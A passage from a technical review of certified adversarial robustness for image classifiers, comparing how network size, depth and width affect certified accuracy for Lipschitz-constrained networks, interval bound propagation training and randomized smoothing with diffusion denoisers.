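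Most Lipschitz-constrained networks are piecewise linear, so they need many flat pieces to approximate an arc. Leino trained networks with 2, 20 and 200 hidden neurons on this dataset. Only the largest, which had 100 times as many neurons as the boundary requires, certified nearly all the points.

The certificate misses a larger share of robust points as more flat surfaces meet at a corner. Consider a cube of side ε that touches such a corner, on the side where the certificate fails. With two surfaces, 79% of the cube lies within ε of the corner and isn't robust. With ten surfaces, only 0.25% does, so nearly every point in the cube is robust but uncertified.

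Leino also proved that Lipschitz certificates don't have this weakness when the network can represent curved functions. For any decision boundary, the distance to the boundary, made negative on one side, is a function with Lipschitz constant 1 that certifies every robust point. He therefore recommends designing smooth activation functions instead of relying on network size.

In the example, the networks with too few neurons blunted the corner and so fitted the data less well. Too little capacity may therefore lower clean accuracy rather than leave many robust images uncertified. This would explain why a perfect verifier could add at most four points of certified accuracy to the 78.1% network from the previous section.

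Leino also warns that capacity added for this purpose may not generalise, because training only rewards a network for rounding off corners near its training images and may leave equally sharp corners near test images. He is cautious about extrapolating from two dimensions to photographs, and the factor of 100 shouldn't be read as an estimate for them.

### Large networks that did no better than small ones

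The networks available before LipNeXt gave these theories little support. Two of the largest used CPL layers, from *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), and SLL layers, from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023). Both layers subtract a correction from their input, scaled so that the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The table gives percentages for these and other designs on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and without generated images. Most of the figures come from *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023), which introduced LiResNet. The LOT and BRONet figures come from the LipNeXt paper.

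| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network (GloRo) | 2M | 77.0 | 60.0 |
| LiResNet, 6 blocks | 5M | 78.7 | 64.4 |
| LOT, 20 layers | 18M | 77.1 | 64.3 |
| LiResNet, 12 blocks | 49M | 81.3 | 66.9 |
| BRONet | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| CPL, largest version | 236M | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| SLL, largest version | 236M | 73.3 | 65.8 |

CPL with 236M parameters did no better than LiResNet with 5M and only 0.1 points better than LOT with 18M. SLL did slightly better than CPL, although the LipNeXt paper lists SLL at 64.8% instead of 65.8%.

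On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small images in 200 classes, the same paper lists an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters and 23.2% certified accuracy. The LiResNet paper gives the same accuracy but lists the network at 236 million parameters, so the network's true size is uncertain. LiResNet is much smaller than either figure, and it reached 29.0% with 5 million parameters.

The designs in these comparisons differ in much more than size, so the comparisons don't show that size was useless. When Hu and colleagues put SLL layers into their 12-block network, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 59.5%. They concluded that the large SLL network performed well mainly because it had so many parameters. If so, size helped SLL, but a better design matched the large network's performance with far fewer parameters.

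The two LiResNets share a design, so comparing them is a fairer test of size. The larger one has almost ten times as many parameters and scores 2.5 points higher on CIFAR-10, 2.0 higher on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 higher on Tiny ImageNet, which is between 0.5 and 0.8 points per doubling of parameters.

Parameter counts are also a poor guide to compute, because convolutional layers reuse their weights and fully connected layers don't. Some designs spend much of their training time enforcing the Lipschitz constraint. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares layer designs by training time and memory use as well as accuracy and certified robustness. Brau and colleagues cite the comparison as evidence that layers like CPL and SLL, which add their input back to their output, improve performance. They don't rank the designs, because the best choice depends on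 the available memory and compute and the target radius.

BRONet (Lai et al., 2025) also improved mainly through its design. In the LipNeXt paper's CIFAR-10 comparison, it scores 0.8 points higher than a LiResNet with 83M parameters.

### Why depth didn't help

Ordinary image networks improved greatly when they became deeper, but certified networks often got worse. Hu and colleagues trained three kinds of network at three depths, all with 256 channels (the number of values computed at each position in the picture). Their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, in per cent, were:

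| Blocks | Convolutional network | Ordinary residual network | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0 | 60.3 | 65.5 |
| 12 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 66.3 |
| 18 | Training failed | 60.1 | 66.6 |

The convolutional network lost almost five points when its depth doubled. The residual network, in which each block adds a correction to its input, had no change in score. LiResNet improved, but going from 12 to 18 blocks added only 0.3 points. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100.

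Hu and colleagues attribute the residual network's poor results to a loose bound. If a block returns x + g(x) and the correction g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K. This bound is exact only if the correction points in the same direction as the input, and in high dimensions unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. If K is 0.5 and the correction is perpendicular to the input, the block stretches its input by a factor of √(1 + 0.5²), or about 1.12, while the bound is 1.5. Over 12 such blocks, the bound would be 34 times too high. A network trained with that bound must shrink its corrections much more than is needed for robustness.

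LiResNet avoids most of this by making g a single convolution and placing the nonlinear activation after the block. The block is then linear, so a standard numerical method estimates its Lipschitz constant accurately.

Switching to transformers hasn't helped. Their attention layers multiply one function of the input by another, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. Hu and colleagues tried modified attention layers with a finite constant, but none performed nearly as well as LiResNet. Brau and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no transformer has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

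### How LipNeXt makes orthogonal layers affordable

The tightest Lipschitz bounds come from orthogonal weight matrices like those in LOT, because the product of the layers' constants is exactly 1 at any depth. But most designs store ordinary matrices and convert them to orthogonal ones at every training step. For convolutions, designs such as BRONet must also convert the image to a frequency representation and back. These steps take a lot of compute and are hard to run at the low numerical precision that makes large networks practical to train.

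LipNeXt stores weights that are already orthogonal and changes how the optimizer updates them. An ordinary update adds a small correction to the weight matrix, which makes it slightly non-orthogonal. Hu and colleagues instead multiply the matrix by a small rotation in the direction that reduces the loss. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so it stays orthogonal after every step.

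Computing an exact rotation requires a matrix exponential, which is slow. In a large network, though, the steps are so small that the first few terms of the exponential's series are almost exact. If A is the matrix describing the step, then for the smallest steps the rotation is approximately

I + A + ½A²,

where I is the identity matrix. The whole update adds at most five matrix multiplications. Rounding errors build up over many steps, so at the end of every epoch the program replaces each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Without that correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

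LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution applied to a single channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the whole picture, possibly reversing its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels, a quarter by default, by one position up, down, left or right, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels at each position. With no shifts, certified accuracy fell to 53.6%, because the network couldn't relate different parts of the picture. Shifting every channel gave 67.4%.

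LipNeXt's main advantage is that it makes much larger networks practical to train. On eight H100 GPUs, an ImageNet epoch takes 8.9 minutes for the 1B-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for the 86M-parameter BRONet. LipNeXt's lead in certified accuracy is much smaller when the networks are similar in size. With 64M parameters and no generated images, it beats the 68M-parameter BRONet by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 and by 1.1 on CIFAR-100.

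Leino's argument applies less strictly to LipNeXt than to earlier designs. LipNeXt's activation function is piecewise linear, because it takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. But the last step before classification computes the length of each channel across all positions, so the network as a whole can have curved contours. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether this matters.

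### Widening the network from 64M to 1B parameters

To measure the effect of size, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes at an ℓ2 radius of 1. They kept the depth at 32 layers and varied the width (the number of channels). Each layer contains two square matrices, so multiplying the width by √2 doubles the number of parameters. In the table, accuracies and shares are in per cent and gaps are in percentage points. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

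| Parameters | Clean | Certified | Gap | Certified share of correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64M | 40.5 | 22.9 | 17.6 | 56.5 |
| 128M | 43.5 | 24.5 | 19.0 | 56.3 |
| 256M | 45.8 | 26.2 | 19.6 | 57.2 |
| 512M | 48.5 | 28.2 | 20.3 | 58.1 |
| 1B | 51.7 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 58.0 |

In straight-line fits, certified accuracy rises by 1.8 points per doubling of parameters and clean accuracy by 2.7. The four successive gains in certified accuracy are 1.6, 1.7, 2.0 and 1.8 points, with no downward trend within this range. Each weight is applied at every position in the image, so doubling the parameters also roughly doubles the compute for each pass over the data. Doubling training compute therefore also adds about 1.8 points of certified accuracy, provided that the number of epochs stayed the same.

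Whether certified accuracy gets closer to clean accuracy with scale depends on the measure. The gap widens from 17.6 to 21.7 percentage points, but the share of correct predictions that are certified rises slightly, from 56.5% to 58.0%.

The largest network's accuracy is 11.2 percentage points higher than the smallest's, but its certified accuracy is 7.1 points higher, so the gap between the two measures widens. The share of correctly classified images that are certified still rises, because the gain in certified accuracy is 63% of the gain in accuracy, while the smallest network certifies 56.5% of the images it classifies correctly.

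The gap in points is the better measure of how far certified accuracy trails clean accuracy, but the share is more useful for judging whether larger networks have proportionally larger margins. The share rose by only 1.5 percentage points across a sixteenfold increase in size, and it didn't rise at every step.

The sweep doesn't test the Bubeck–Sellke law directly, because the law is about fitting training images and the table reports accuracy on test images. The table shows no apparent threshold above which a smooth fit becomes possible. The 400 classes contain about 500,000 training images, and with the effective dimension of 2,000 that Bubeck and Sellke assumed for ImageNet, the law would require about a billion parameters. The largest network would only just reach that threshold. With an effective dimension of 40, all five networks would be above it.

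### Making it deeper instead

Hu and colleagues also varied the depth in two ways. They first kept the width at 2,048, so the number of parameters grew from 64M to 1B as layers were added. They then kept the total at 1B parameters and made deeper networks narrower. The results, again in per cent on 400 classes at a radius of 1, were:

| Layers | Clean, width 2,048 | Certified, width 2,048 | Clean, 1B parameters | Certified, 1B parameters |
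|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30.7 | 22.4 | 49.5 | 28.6 |
| 16 | 43.5 | 24.7 | 50.4 | 29.2 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 26.2 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
| 64 | 47.0 | 26.9 | 51.2 | 29.6 |
| 128 | 47.5 | 26.8 | 50.1 | 28.9 |

At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy stops improving after 64 layers. At 1B parameters, 32 layers are best, but networks with 8 and 128 layers both come within 1.5 points.

Both halves of the last row describe the same configuration, since a 128-layer network with 1B parameters has a width of 2,048, but the certified accuracy is 26.8% in one experiment and 28.9% in the other. Hu and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could come from different training settings, random variation or a mistake in the tables. The 8-layer network's clean accuracy of 30.7% also looks wrong, since it would mean that 73% of its correct predictions were certified, a far higher share than for any other network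 in the study.

Going from 32 to 128 layers added 0.6 points if the 26.8% figure for the 128-layer network is right, and 2.7 points if the 28.9% figure is. Widening the 32-layer network to the same total size added 3.8 points, so width was the better use of parameters in either case. The conclusion that depth stops helping is much less certain, because depth was still helping at 128 layers if 28.9% is right.

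The 2.1-point discrepancy is also larger than the average gain from doubling the number of parameters in the width experiment. The paper gives no error ranges, so it's hard to know how reliable a single comparison is. The trend in width is more convincing because its five networks improve in similar steps. Random errors of two points would probably have made those steps much less even.

### All of ImageNet at one and two billion parameters

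Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt at two sizes on the full 1,000 classes. They trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1, because a network tuned for the larger radius is less accurate at the smaller one. The table compares them with earlier designs, in per cent.

| Network | Parameters | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
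| LiResNet | 51M | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86M | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86M | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Doubling LipNeXt from 1B to 2B parameters added 0.9 points at a radius of 36/255 and 1.3 points at a radius of 1. The gain at a radius of 1 is smaller than the 1.8 points per doubling in the 400-class sweep. Gains may be starting to shrink at this size, or they may be smaller because the task has more classes. One doubling on a different dataset isn't enough to tell which.

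At a radius of 1, the gap between clean and certified accuracy narrowed slightly, from 19.1 to 18.6 points, whereas it widened in every step of the sweep. At a radius of 36/255, it grew from 15.6 to 15.8 points. These changes are too small to establish a trend in either direction.

At a radius of 1, the 2B-parameter network leads LiResNet by eight points, but the two differ in both design and size. At 36/255, it leads the best earlier network in the table, BRONet trained with generated images, by only half a point, and that network has less than a twentieth of the parameters. The generated images helped BRONet slightly more than switching to a LipNeXt network with 12 times the parameters would have. Hu and colleagues didn't train LipNeXt with generated images on ImageNet, so the gain from combining them is unknown.

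### Where the larger network certifies less

Without generated images, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt with 64M and 256M parameters on three smaller datasets. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, when its size quadrupled:

| Dataset | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +3.5 | +2.0 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | +4.1 | +2.8 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | +3.0 | +3.0 | +4.1 | +2.8 |

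On CIFAR-10, the larger network is better on clean images and at the smallest radius, but worse at the two larger radii. At 108/255, certified accuracy falls from 45.9% to 43.3%. On CIFAR-100, the gain shrinks as the radius grows but stays positive, and on Tiny ImageNet the larger network is clearly better at every radius.

Hu and colleagues attribute the losses to robust overfitting, in which robustness keeps improving on the training images but stalls or falls on test images. They blame the overfitting on the small dataset. This is plausible, but they don't report certified accuracy on the training images, which would test it directly.

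Another possibility is that the larger network trades robustness at large radii for accuracy at small ones. The paper tests the same CIFAR-10 network at all three radii. AOL makes the opposite trade, with higher certified accuracy than either LipNeXt network at 108/255 but clean accuracy 10 to 13 points lower.

The results with generated images suggest that overfitting was the main cause. Adding these images raised the 256M-parameter network's certified accuracy by 11.6 points at 108/255, about twice the gain at 36/255. Increasing the network's size then no longer reduced accuracy. Doubling it to 512M parameters added 2.5 points at 36/255, 0.6 at 72/255 and 0.9 at 108/255. On CIFAR-100, the gains at the same radii were 4.0, 0.7 and 0.8 points.

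How much capacity is useful seems to depend on both the number of training images and the radius. On ImageNet, which has a much larger training set than CIFAR-10, a bigger network gained certified accuracy even at a radius of 1. With only the 50,000 real images of CIFAR-10, a bigger network gained certified accuracy at 36/255 but lost it at 108/255. This helps reconcile the ImageNet sweep with Prach and Lampert's claim that data is the main bottleneck.

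Even when trained with generated images, large networks do only slightly better than smaller ones at the larger radii. On CIFAR-10, the 512M-parameter LipNeXt leads the 68M-parameter BRONet in certified accuracy by 3.4 points at a radius of 36/255, but by only 1.3 points at 108/255.

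## Larger networks trained with bound propagation

Widening a Lipschitz-constrained network raised its certified accuracy steadily up to a billion parameters, but those certificates cover ℓ2 perturbations. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the main approach is to train on propagated bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval bound propagation (IBP) as the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods. Researchers have mostly used these methods on much smaller networks. On CIFAR-10, at the usual radii of 2/255 and 8/255, doubling the width of the standard network has raised certified accuracy by about half a percentage point on average.

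### Three sizes of network

Gowal and colleagues trained convolutional networks of three sizes with IBP. They compared the sizes most carefully on MNIST at a radius of 0.4, a large perturbation because pixel values run from 0 to 1. They trained each network ten times and certified it with interval bounds alone. The parameter counts below are for the CIFAR-10 versions. The MNIST versions have somewhat fewer parameters because the images are smaller.

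| Network | Layers | Parameters | Median certified accuracy | Middle half of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 471K | 75.1 | 73.4–76.9 |
| Medium | 7 | 1.2M | 82.0 | 81.9–82.4 |
| Large | 7 | 17M | 83.7 | 83.3–84.0 |

The medium network has 2.5 times as many parameters as the small one and scores 6.9 points higher, and the large network has 14 times as many as the medium one but scores only 1.7 points higher. The gain per doubling of parameters fell from about 5 points to less than half a point, although the small network also has fewer layers, which may explain part of its low score.

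On CIFAR-10, their best networks certified 50.0% of test images at 2/255 and 32.0% at 8/255, with clean accuracies of 70.2% and 49.5%. The team writes that a larger model was important for competitive results at 2/255. At 8/255, the network's accuracy under attack was 34.8%, so a perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most 2.8 points. The main problem is that the network misclassifies half the unperturbed images.

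The team also trained an 8M-parameter WideResNet on ImageNet images shrunk to 64×64 pixels. The network classified 16.0% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 51.2% for ordinary training. At a radius of only 1/255, 6.1% of the images could be certified.

Gowal and colleagues noticed that IBP training leaves many filter weights close to zero, and concluded that it strongly limits a network's capacity, which is a reason to prefer larger models. But intervals can explode in the intermediate layers of larger models, so the team started each run with a perturbation radius of zero and raised it slowly. In the MNIST experiment, no network trained without that schedule got above 11.35% accuracy.

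### Why intervals widen faster than outputs

A layer with weight matrix W turns the radii r of its input intervals into |W|r, where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. Suppose a network has two linear layers with 100 neurons between them, and each weight is +1 or −1 at random. If one pixel changes by ε, the change reaches each output along 100 paths, each of which contributes +ε or −ε. Most contributions cancel, so the output moves by about 8ε on average. Interval arithmetic drops the signs before adding, so it gives a bound of 100ε.

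With 400 neurons in the middle layer, the output moves by about 16ε and the interval radius is 400ε. Quadrupling the width doubles the overestimate, from about 12 times to 25 times.

In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) measure this with a ratio they call tightness, τ. It is the radius of the smallest box that contains the true outputs, divided by the radius that interval arithmetic gives. A tightness of 1 means the intervals are as small as possible. In the example, τ is about 0.08 with 100 neurons and 0.04 with 400.

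For two linear layers with normally distributed random weights and d neurons between them, they proved that tightness τ is close to 1.25/√d, or 0.056 for 500 neurons. Tightness falls much faster with depth, because τ for a network of L layers is at most the two-layer value raised to the power L/2 (rounded down). With 500 neurons per layer, τ is at most 0.003 for four layers and 0.0002 for six. The usual activation function, which zeroes negative values, raises the two-layer value by a factor of about 1.4 in wide networks because it switches off half the paths.

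*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) calculates how wide the intervals become before training. Under a common default initialization, each layer multiplies their average width by √n/4, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. In the large network of Gowal and colleagues, one fully connected layer has 32,768 inputs per neuron, so it multiplies the width by 45. The four convolutional layers before it multiply the width by 6, 6, 8.5 and 8.5. Together, the five layers widen the intervals more than 100,000-fold. The network's real outputs don't grow like this, because the initialization is designed to keep ordinary signals at a stable size.

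Shi and colleagues start with weights small enough that each layer leaves the average interval width unchanged. In the layer with 32,768 inputs, this makes the weights about 45 times smaller. They also rescale the signals at every layer and penalise wide intervals early in training. This method certified 35.0% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255 after 160 epochs, while an earlier method had used 2,000. It beat the previous results with the same architecture and 20 to 60 times less training compute.

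Shrinking all the weights stabilizes training, but it doesn't tighten the intervals relative to the true outputs, because both shrink by the same factor. To tighten them, training has to make the signs of the paths agree or switch paths off. Shi and colleagues found that IBP training pushes neurons into a state where they output zero for every allowed perturbation. These neurons have very tight intervals but contribute nothing to the classification, so some of the added capacity is unused.

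### What a tight network gives up

Mao and colleagues proved that the intervals of a two-layer linear network are exact only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign. This severely restricts what the network can compute. Suppose two pixels both raise the score for "cat", and one of them also raises the score for "dog". If no weights are zero, the other pixel must raise the score for "dog" too. With ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 input-output effects can have freely chosen signs, and the conditions become stricter with more layers.

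Another of their results explains why trained networks still need to be wide. If images with thousands of pixel values vary in only k independent ways, a linear network can compress each image to k numbers and restore it perfectly, but the intervals become wider. In a randomly oriented compression to 100 numbers, interval arithmetic widens them about 64-fold, and even the tightest possible intervals widen eightfold. If the middle layer is as wide as the input, the network can copy every value without widening the intervals. Networks trained on intervals may therefore need far more width than the data would otherwise require.

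To measure how much tightness different training methods produce, Mao and colleagues compared five of them on the same four-layer convolutional network. They certified the networks with a strong verifier that splits difficult cases into smaller ones. The methods differ in how heavily they rely on intervals:

- Adversarial training and COLT don't use interval bounds.
- IBP-R uses them as a weak penalty alongside adversarial training.
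- SABR propagates a smaller box, placed where an attack does damage, instead of the whole allowed region.

The figures for COLT and IBP-R accuracy come from earlier papers. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Method | τ at 2/255 | Clean | Certified | τ at 8/255 | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.001 | 81.2 | – | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
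| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

At 2/255, the networks with loose intervals certify more images than the one trained with plain IBP, because their clean accuracy is much higher and the verifier doesn't rely on the intervals alone. At 8/255, the networks with tighter intervals certify more despite their low clean accuracy. The restrictions that tightness imposes therefore matter most at the larger radius, where they may also prevent a bigger network from using its capacity.

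### Depth and width after training

Mao and colleagues then trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10, using IBP at 2/255. Certified accuracy on the training images rose up to seven layers and then fell, although a deeper network should be able to fit its training data at least as well. Tightness fell quickly up to seven layers and then rose. The team suggests that training has to restrict deeper networks more heavily to keep their intervals usable, and that this restriction outweighs the added capacity.

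The team also varied the width of CNN7, the usual seven-layer network in this field, from half to 16 times its standard value. Certified accuracy rose with each increase in width, but by less each time, and tightness fell only gradually. This agrees with the theory, in which tightness at initialization falls exponentially with depth but only as one over the square root of width.

These two sweeps measured accuracy on training images, so they show how well a network fits under interval training but not how well it generalises. The team compared test accuracy at only a few widths. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent and gains in percentage points.

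| Dataset and radius | Method | Standard width | Double width | Certified gain | Clean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 55.85 | 56.18 | +0.33 | +0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 60.87 | 62.03 | +1.16 | +2.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 62.84 | 63.28 | +0.44 | +0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 34.17 | 33.98 | −0.19 | +0.48 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 34.12 | 34.95 | +0.83 | +0.78 |
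| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 19.46 | 19.92 | +0.46 | +0.07 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 21.21 | 21.36 | +0.15 | +0.34 |

Mao and colleagues write that the added width improves certified accuracy in all settings, but with IBP at 8/255 it fell slightly. The average gain on CIFAR-10 is 0.5 points. Doubling the width multiplies the parameter count by two to four, depending on whether the fully connected layer also becomes wider, so each doubling of parameters adds about 0.25 to 0.5 points. On Tiny ImageNet, going from half to standard width added 0.7 points with either method, more than the next doubling did.

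The table has no error ranges, and differences this small could easily come from details of training. Mao and colleagues used the same initialization, regularization and training schedule as Shi and colleagues, but their standard-width IBP network certified 34.2% at 8/255, rather than the 35.0% Shi and colleagues reported. That 0.8-point difference is larger than all but two of the certified gains in the table. The evidence that width helps is that six of the seven changes are positive, not the size of any one change.

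Networks that start small gain much more. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, Mao and colleagues widened a fully connected network with six hidden layers from 100 to 200 and then 400 neurons per layer. Certified accuracy rose from 67.7% to 73.8% and then 79.9%, while tightness fell from 0.87 to 0.80. The parameter count grew from about 130,000 to 1.1 million, so each doubling of it added around 4 points. The widest network is still far behind CNN7, which certifies 98.1% at the same radius.

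CNN7 also did better than the four-layer network in the earlier table. It certified 4.6 points more at 2/255 and 3.2 more at 8/255 with IBP, and 5.1 and 2.9 points more with SABR. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image for CNN7 and 200 for the smaller network, which probably accounts for some of the difference. As in the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, moving from a small network to a medium-sized one helped considerably, and further growth helped much less.

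### Tuning and better optimization

Mao and colleagues defend the modest gains from width by comparing them with several years of progress in training methods. That progress has been slow at 8/255. The best IBP network of Gowal and colleagues certified 32.0% in 2018, Shi and colleagues reached 35.0% in 2021, and the wide SABR network of 2023 matched that result. SortNet reached 41.8% at the same radius with generated images. Progress at 2/255 was much faster, from 50.0% in 2018 to 63.3% for the wide SABR network.

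Better tuning explains a good part of the apparent progress. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, evaluates the methods under the same conditions, with carefully tuned training schedules and settings. Almost all of them beat their published results, by margins as large as the improvements claimed for new methods. The advantage of recent methods over older ones shrank considerably once both were tuned equally well.

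This makes it risky to infer the effect of size by comparing networks from different papers. A larger network may look better because its designers tuned it more carefully, or worse because they reused settings chosen for a smaller one. *CTBENCH* also reports that certified networks make many of the same mistakes, and that reducing regularization in the right way is crucial, especially at large radii. Both findings fit the idea that these training methods share restrictions that limit the networks, and that making a network larger doesn't by itself remove them.

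Tuning is still a research topic. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses multi-objective hyperparameter optimisation, which searches for settings that do well on several measures at once.

Tighter bounds might remove some of those restrictions. Convex relaxations preserve some of the relationships between neurons that intervals discard, so training would have less need to line up signs or switch off neurons. Gowal and colleagues suggested using tighter bounds early in training for deeper and wider models. Yet networks trained on tighter bounds have often had lower certified accuracy than those trained on intervals.

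The usual explanation is that tighter bounds make the training loss jagged and very sensitive to small changes in the weights, so the optimizer gets stuck. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) tests smoothing the loss by averaging it over random Gaussian perturbations. The method has a gradient-free version and a much more efficient gradient-based one. In many settings, training this way with tight bounds outperforms the best earlier methods on the same architecture.

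So part of the shortfall comes from optimization rather than the networks' capacity. Because the comparison holds the architecture fixed, it doesn't settle whether better optimization would let larger networks gain more. The compute needed for tight bounds is another obstacle. When Gowal and colleagues trained the small MNIST network, each epoch took 3.5 seconds with IBP and two minutes with a method based on tighter bounds. They couldn't scale the slower method beyond their medium network.

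### What intervals cannot certify

Some limits would remain even with perfect optimization. Consider a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 and then falls again:

f(x) = max(x, 0) − 2·max(x − 1, 0).

Suppose a network's output is the sum of two terms that depend on an input x, and a positive output means "cat". For x between 0.5 and 1.5, the output always lies between 0.5 and 1, so every input in that range is classified as a cat. Interval arithmetic puts the first term between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second between −1 and 0, so it puts the total between −0.5 and 1.5. The certificate fails because this range includes negative values. The range is too wide because interval arithmetic bounds each term separately, even though both depend on the same x.

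A different network might compute this function with tighter intervals, but according to Mao and colleagues' summary, Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2022 that interval analysis can't precisely capture functions with points of non-invertibility. The peak in the example is such a point, because inputs on either side of it give the same output. In an earlier paper, Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that networks certifiable with intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

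The two results are compatible if a network can always get closer to the function but never match it exactly. Extra capacity could then reduce the error from intervals, much as Leino argued for Lipschitz certificates. Neither result gives the network size needed for photographs, and the existence of a suitable network doesn't mean that training would find it.

### Too few sizes for a scaling law

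No study of bound propagation described here covers enough network sizes to fit a scaling law for test accuracy. Gowal and colleagues compared three sizes spanning a factor of 36 in parameters. Mao and colleagues tested two widths of CNN7 on CIFAR-10 and three on Tiny ImageNet. If the standard CNN7 has 17M parameters, as Gowal and colleagues' large network does, the double-width version has roughly 35M to 70M, compared with 2 billion for the largest LipNeXt. The sweep up to 16 times the standard width covers a much larger range, but only for accuracy on training images.

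The results above also cover a narrow range of architectures, and most come from plain convolutional networks with at most seven layers. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness as a security measure, notes that until very recently these training methods worked for only a few types of network.

A scaling law with only a size term and a floor has three constants, so it can fit results from three network sizes exactly whether or not the law is right. Such a fit to the MNIST medians of Gowal and colleagues gives an exponent of about 1.7, seven times the one for adversarial training, and a plateau almost exactly at the large network's 83.7%. The results for the fully connected networks of Mao and colleagues hardly flatten between 130,000 and 1.1 million parameters. The architecture is different and the radius is smaller, so the two sets of results don't contradict each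 other, but a curve fitted to either one would not usefully predict the other.

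## Randomized smoothing, where the base network can grow freely

Lipschitz constraints and interval training both restrict the network they certify. Randomized smoothing doesn't, because its certificate depends only on how a base network classifies noisy copies of an image. The base network can have any size and architecture, and can be a large model that somebody else trained for ordinary classification. On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as the best Lipschitz-constrained network, but it takes thousands of times as many passes through a network to certify each image.

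### What the base network has to do

In practice, certification usually uses only the winning class's share of the votes. If p is a statistical lower bound on that share and is above one half, the radius formula simplifies to σ·Φ⁻¹(p). At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires a p of 84.1%, and a radius of 1 requires 97.7%.

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. An ImageNet picture of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, so certifying an ℓ2 radius of 1 with σ = 0.5 means adding noise with a typical ℓ2 norm of about 194. More noise gives a larger radius for the same share of votes, but it also destroys more of the information in the picture, which no base network can recover.

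Networks trained on clean images do badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base networks on noisy images. In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which instead puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier.

### Certificates from off-the-shelf models

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models learn to remove noise of many strengths, so the team chose the setting that matches σ, ran the model once on each noisy copy and gave the result to a standard classifier. For ImageNet, they combined a 552M-parameter diffusion model with a 305M-parameter classifier that is 88.6% accurate on ordinary images, without training either. The table gives the smoothed classifier's accuracy in per cent on 1,000 test images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each.

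| Noise σ | Clean | Radius 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The certified accuracy of 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 was 14 points above the best earlier result. At a radius of 3, though, the system was 10 points behind the best network trained specifically for smoothing. Carlini and colleagues think the diffusion model adds details that weren't in the original when an image is very noisy, and that some of those details belong to the wrong class.

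Training the diffusion model on the full range of noise levels helped. In a CIFAR-10 test at σ = 0.5, the classifier correctly labeled 60.1% of images cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that noise level, and 72.3% of images cleaned by one trained on the full range.

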